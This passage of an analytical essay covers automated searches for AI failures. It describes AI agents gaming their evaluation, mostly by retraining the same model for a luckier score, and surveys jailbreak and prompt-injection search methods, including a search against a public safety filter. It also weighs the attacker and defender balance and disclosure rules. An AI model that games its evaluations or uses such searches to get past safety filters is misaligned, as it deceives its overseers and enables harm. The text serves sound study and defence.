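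When the agents used several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced almost every failure under Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents new scenarios and questions the target over several turns. Petri is closer to a renewed search than a fixed benchmark, although it doesn't evolve its scenarios against the retrained model. The fixes were far from complete. In two of the sycophancy runs, for example, the best methods closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

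#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, to propose their own methods. The researchers had up to eight hours and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the human idea.

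The comparison gives the agents an advantage, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents did so constantly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 methods, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability, but this may be due more to the lack of feedback than to the quality of the ideas. Specialists at the leading companies might have done better.

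In a second experiment, agents started from one of the human ideas in 30 runs and without one in another 30, and did about equally well. Both groups could read the same published research, so this doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas altogether.

#### Side effects and cheating

The check on general ability disqualified a method only if its score on any of three benchmarks was clearly below the original model's. Because the samples were small, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score fell for all ten of the reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within the margin of error, but together they look more like a real loss of ability than chance, though some models were used for more than one failure, so the ten comparisons don't all have separate baselines.

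A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agent retrained the same model to try for a luckier score. The paper reports none of the 39 as successes. The monitor may have missed some cheating, and Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward could manipulate the evaluation in ways that theirs did not.

#### A test on a larger model

Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72%. However, the agent was optimising its score on this same audit, so the 65% is not an independent measure. Anthropic adds that nobody has tested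 whether the gains from these methods would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The agents also need a measure of the failure before they can start. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation, because the agents have no measure to improve when a failure is new, or too rare in weaker models for anyone to have built a benchmark.

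## What does easy retargeting mean for misuse and its prevention?

Anyone who runs a search for failures ends up with three things that an attacker could also use: the search code, the evaluator and the failures themselves. These differ in how hard they are to produce and in who benefits most from them, so a rule that makes sense for one may be useless for another.

| | Cost to obtain | Use to an attacker | Use to a defender |
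|---|---|---|---|
| Search code | Almost nothing | Saves setting-up time | Saves setting-up time |
| Evaluator | From one line of code to a large engineering project | Shows which attempts work | Shows whether a fix works |
| Failures found | The cost of a search, or nothing once someone publishes them | Work immediately, without any skill | Become training data |

The search code is the hardest to control, because much of it is already public and most of its uses are harmless. The circle-packing search described earlier fits in a single script. Combining such tools also takes less skill than it used to. Help Net Security reports that Dreadnode's agent let one operator describe goals in plain language and run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. The reported success rate was 85%, but Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about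 the leading models of 2026.

Evaluators vary much more in how hard they are to obtain. A list of stock phrases can detect refusals, but Kramár and colleagues needed an unreleased version of Gemini to judge whether a reply was harmful. Even a good judge model can only detect text that looks like dangerous instructions. Finding out whether the instructions would work takes expertise or an experiment, and the people who would gain most from a jailbreak usually lack the expertise and can't run the experiment.

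An evaluator can also become a target. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the filter that *Claudini*'s agents attacked, has public weights, so an attacker can search for inputs that get past it without sending any queries to a company that uses it.

Of the three, only the failures can be used immediately by an unskilled person, but they can quickly lose their value. After Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2, only one of 300 held-out prompts still worked. The developer of a hosted model can replace it for everyone at once, but downloaded copies of the old model stay vulnerable to published failures.

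### An inverted score in drug discovery

The best-known example of an inverted score comes from drug discovery. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues had software that proposes candidate drugs and normally penalises predicted toxicity. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, their 2022 paper, reported that the software produced 40,000 candidates after they turned the penalty into a reward. Ekins, one of the four, has since described the case in talks.

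Nobody made or tested any of the candidates, so Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, conclude only that such a search is easy to redirect and productive once redirected. The case doesn't show how toxic the 40,000 candidates are, only that they scored well on a prediction. Because a search favours candidates that its evaluator scores too highly, some of them probably reflect the predictor's mistakes.

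A month later, von Csefalvay (2022) replied in *A different shade of grey* that the inversion was easy and obvious to anyone in the field. He disputed that it made anyone less safe, because proposing candidates is not the main obstacle to harm. A good score doesn't mean that anyone could make the substance at a reasonable cost, let alone use it. He argued that anyone able to overcome those obstacles has long had the tools to propose candidates. He expected restrictions on the software to slow legitimate research without stopping a determined adversary.

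This reply depends on the later obstacles staying in place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Sarin shortcut* (2025), an opinion piece, agrees that the main barrier has been restricted materials, not a lack of knowledge, but argues that AI is weakening that barrier. Advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the chemical weapons ban, raise a related concern in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some laboratories now run experiments for remote customers. If customers combine those services with AI design tools, authorities that monitor purchases of chemicals and equipment may see only part of what is happening. The advisers describe this as possible in principle and cite no case of it.

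How much work remains after finding a successful attack on an AI model depends on what the model can do. A jailbroken chatbot returns text that a person still has to act on, but a hijacked agent may carry out the harmful action itself. Finding the right input can then be most of what the attacker has to do.

### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The usual argument that attackers gain more is that they need only one failure, while a defender has to find them all. Suppose a model has 20 separate weaknesses, and the developer's search finds and fixes each one with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one survives is

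$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A surviving weakness does harm only if an attacker finds it, though. An attacker with a small budget might have a 5% chance of finding any given weakness. The chance that this attacker finds at least one survivor is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.05)^{20} \approx 5\%$$

If a hundred such attackers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds rises back to about 64%. A developer of a popular model therefore has to worry about the combined effort of everyone who attacks it.

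The calculation also assumes that the attackers' searches are independent of the developer's. If both sides run the same public code with similar proposal models, they will tend to find the same weaknesses, which the developer can fix before release. Developers therefore have good reason to run every public attack themselves, and to use several proposal models, since an attacker may use a different one.

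The opposing argument is that defenders have better access to the model, more computing power and the ability to retrain. Access matters for closed models because only the developer can run AutoDAN and most of *Claudini*'s methods on them directly. Outsiders have to use weaker searches, or search on an open model and hope that the results transfer.

Some evidence suggests that defenses have improved. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run public jailbreaking contests since September 2024. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that contestants in the first one often jailbroke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. He says that models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually jailbreak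 them within about a day. According to Fredrikson, models have since become substantially more robust, and fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading ones.

Fredrikson's company works for the developers he praises, and the article gives no success rates. Part of the extra difficulty also arises because contestants now attack agents, often by planting text in web pages or forum posts, which takes more technical skill than typing to a chatbot. Agents like Dreadnode's could supply some of that skill. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda of Dreadnode told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at finding new kinds of attack, but nobody has formally compared them with the agent.

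Other evidence favours attackers. A renewed search still broke 39% of the cells after Llama 2's retraining. Adapted attacks defeated most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Methods that two of *Claudini*'s agents developed on smaller models succeeded on all 50 test instructions against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection. However, Meta-SecAlign's weights are public, so the researchers had access that outsiders don't have to a closed model.

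Easy searches also create more work for developers than for attackers. An attacker can try a list of supposed failures and use whichever one works. A developer has to decide which are real, which matter and how to fix them without damaging the model. Help Net Security warns that it is easy to mistake a dashboard with 232 critical findings for security, when some of the findings may be scoring errors. If developers can't sort and fix failures as fast as they find them, better searches will help attackers more than developers.

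On balance, developers of closed, hosted models have the advantage if they keep searching and can retrain quickly. With an open model, attackers can run the same searches on the same weights, and the developer can't update copies that other people hold. None of this evidence compares attackers and defenders with equal budgets over several rounds, so it can't show how large either advantage is.

### What should researchers publish?

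*Claudini* releases every attack method its agents discovered, along with the evaluation code. It argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and that publication helps people build defences while secrecy helps only the attackers who would have found the weaknesses anyway. It also calls for developers to use this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence, which they can do only if the tools are available.

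The researchers acknowledge that malicious users could refine their own attacks with the work, but see limited potential for serious misuse because the methods need gradient access to the target and, in their view, don't make jailbreaks much stronger. The need for gradient access protects closed models from direct attack, but not open ones, including open safety filters that other companies may have installed.

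Their own results also complicate the claim that attackers would find the weaknesses anyway. Their agents did far better with the library of published attacks than without it, so a public library evidently makes later searches much more effective. Attackers would have progressed more slowly without the library, but defenders can use it too, so this isn't a decisive argument against publishing.

Besides releasing its methods, Dreadnode printed some of Llama Scout's harmful replies word for word in its paper. Dheekonda confirmed that the company had not coordinated with Meta beforehand. He said the work was "intended primarily for awareness and research demonstration", and that the attack techniques were already public. He had not checked whether the attacks still worked on later versions of the model.

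The techniques were public, which is a reasonable defence of describing them but doesn't justify printing the replies. A reader can learn the success rate, which judge was used and the number of attempts without seeing the replies. Warning Meta in advance could not have protected copies of Llama Scout that people had already downloaded, but it might have helped the company with its next model.

Coordinated disclosure, long established in software security, would have required that notice. The finder tells the owner privately, the two agree on a period for repairs, and the finder then publishes. This works well for a specific failure with an identifiable owner who can fix it, but less well for an attack algorithm that may affect dozens of models from different companies and that no single patch can stop.

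Staged release suits algorithms better. Researchers might first describe the result, then share the code with developers and vetted researchers, and release it to everyone after developers have had time to test their models. The delay gives defenders a head start, but it has to be short enough for outsiders to check the claims while they still matter. Outside checks are important because automatic judges are often wrong. The people who checked a judge's verdicts for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could find the judge's errors only because they had the replies it had judged.

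Urbina and colleagues withheld much more. According to Ekins, the Swiss laboratory whose conference had prompted the work approved the paper before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed details that the researchers had left in. The paper drew the attention the researchers had wanted from governments, security agencies and scientific bodies. But Ekins now asks whether they should have published it at all, and recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting this kind of work. His question is hard to settle because any help the paper gave a malicious reader would probably stay hidden, unlike the benefit of the attention.

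### Where can controls act?

Refusals by the proposal model are the earliest control on misuse, but Dreadnode avoided them by switching models. Refusals create some extra work for attackers, and they obstruct legitimate testers in the same way.

Vetted access is meant to separate the two groups by checking people's identities. Gray Swan's public contest uses only models with their safeguards in place. Its private tests sometimes use versions without safeguards, and the company admits only vetted participants who have signed nondisclosure agreements, Kahn reports. In the public contest, a person must direct each AI agent being tested, and the company bans anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't.

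The OPCW's advisers list similar measures for companies that sell AI tools for chemistry. Suppliers could verify a user's identity, employer and purpose before granting access to advanced functions, block requests for prohibited substances, and test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. Ekins has suggested waiting lists and controlled online access. These measures work only if the supplier hosts the tool, because someone who runs open software on their own computer bypasses the checks. This is part of why von Csefalvay doubts that access limits would stop a serious adversary.

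Query limits can hinder searches that need many attempts. Lapid and colleagues' smallest search, for example, sent 50,000 queries to its target. If each attempt has a 0.15% chance of success, as in the retraining example, cutting 320 attempts to 20 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 38% to 3%. But an attacker with ten accounts can make 200 attempts, which raises the chance to 26%. Limits also don't stop a search that runs on an open model and sends only its final prompts to the closed one, as AutoDAN's attack on GPT-3.5 did.

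Monitors look for the pattern of a search instead of counting queries. OPCW's advisers list repeated or escalating high-risk requests and anonymous access among possible signs of misuse. A genetic search should be fairly easy to spot because it sends many near-copies of one prompt, and most of them fail. A quality-diversity search is harder to spot because its prompts are designed to differ from one another.

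Attackers are rare, so monitoring has the same false-alarm problem as a judge when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 of a million accounts are running attacks, and a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 90 attackers and about 1,000 innocent users, so about 92% of its flags are wrong. A flag this unreliable justifies a closer look or a temporary limit, but not a ban. Red teams make monitoring harder because their traffic closely resembles an attacker's, and Help Net Security describes the tools for detecting automated red teaming as underdeveloped.

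A developer can also restrict access to the evaluator. If it keeps its deployed safety filter private, attackers can't search against the filter on their own computers. Returning only "allowed" or "blocked", without a score, makes the search harder still because it can't build on near-misses, a limitation GPTFuzzer also has. But keeping the filter private also prevents outside researchers from verifying how good it is, so the developer should give vetted researchers another way to test it.

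Stańczak and Niazi conclude that safeguards in drug design can't depend on expertise, software and data being scarce, because all three are spreading. They favour building controls into the design software and restricting both the most dangerous training data and the capacity to make substances. Controls on making substances also fit von Csefalvay's argument, because if proposing candidates isn't the main obstacle, it makes sense to control the steps that are.

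### Rules on adversarial testing

Testers need permission to do things that developers would otherwise treat as abuse. For instance, Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits users from bypassing its models' safeguards to obtain harmful output unless the company has authorised it in advance. The company therefore decides which researchers may look for failures in its models this way.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, limits that discretion somewhat. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They also agree not to retaliate against them for testing or for publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The protection covers only evaluators the developer has selected, so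 it offers little to a researcher who finds a failure uninvited.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse of powerful models in January 2025. OPCW's advisers cite its emphasis on spotting high-risk users early, through signs such as unusual access and irregular computing workloads. An authorised failure search could easily produce both signs. A developer that follows this advice needs to know in advance which accounts belong to approved testers and what they have agreed to test, because their queries may look exactly like an attack.
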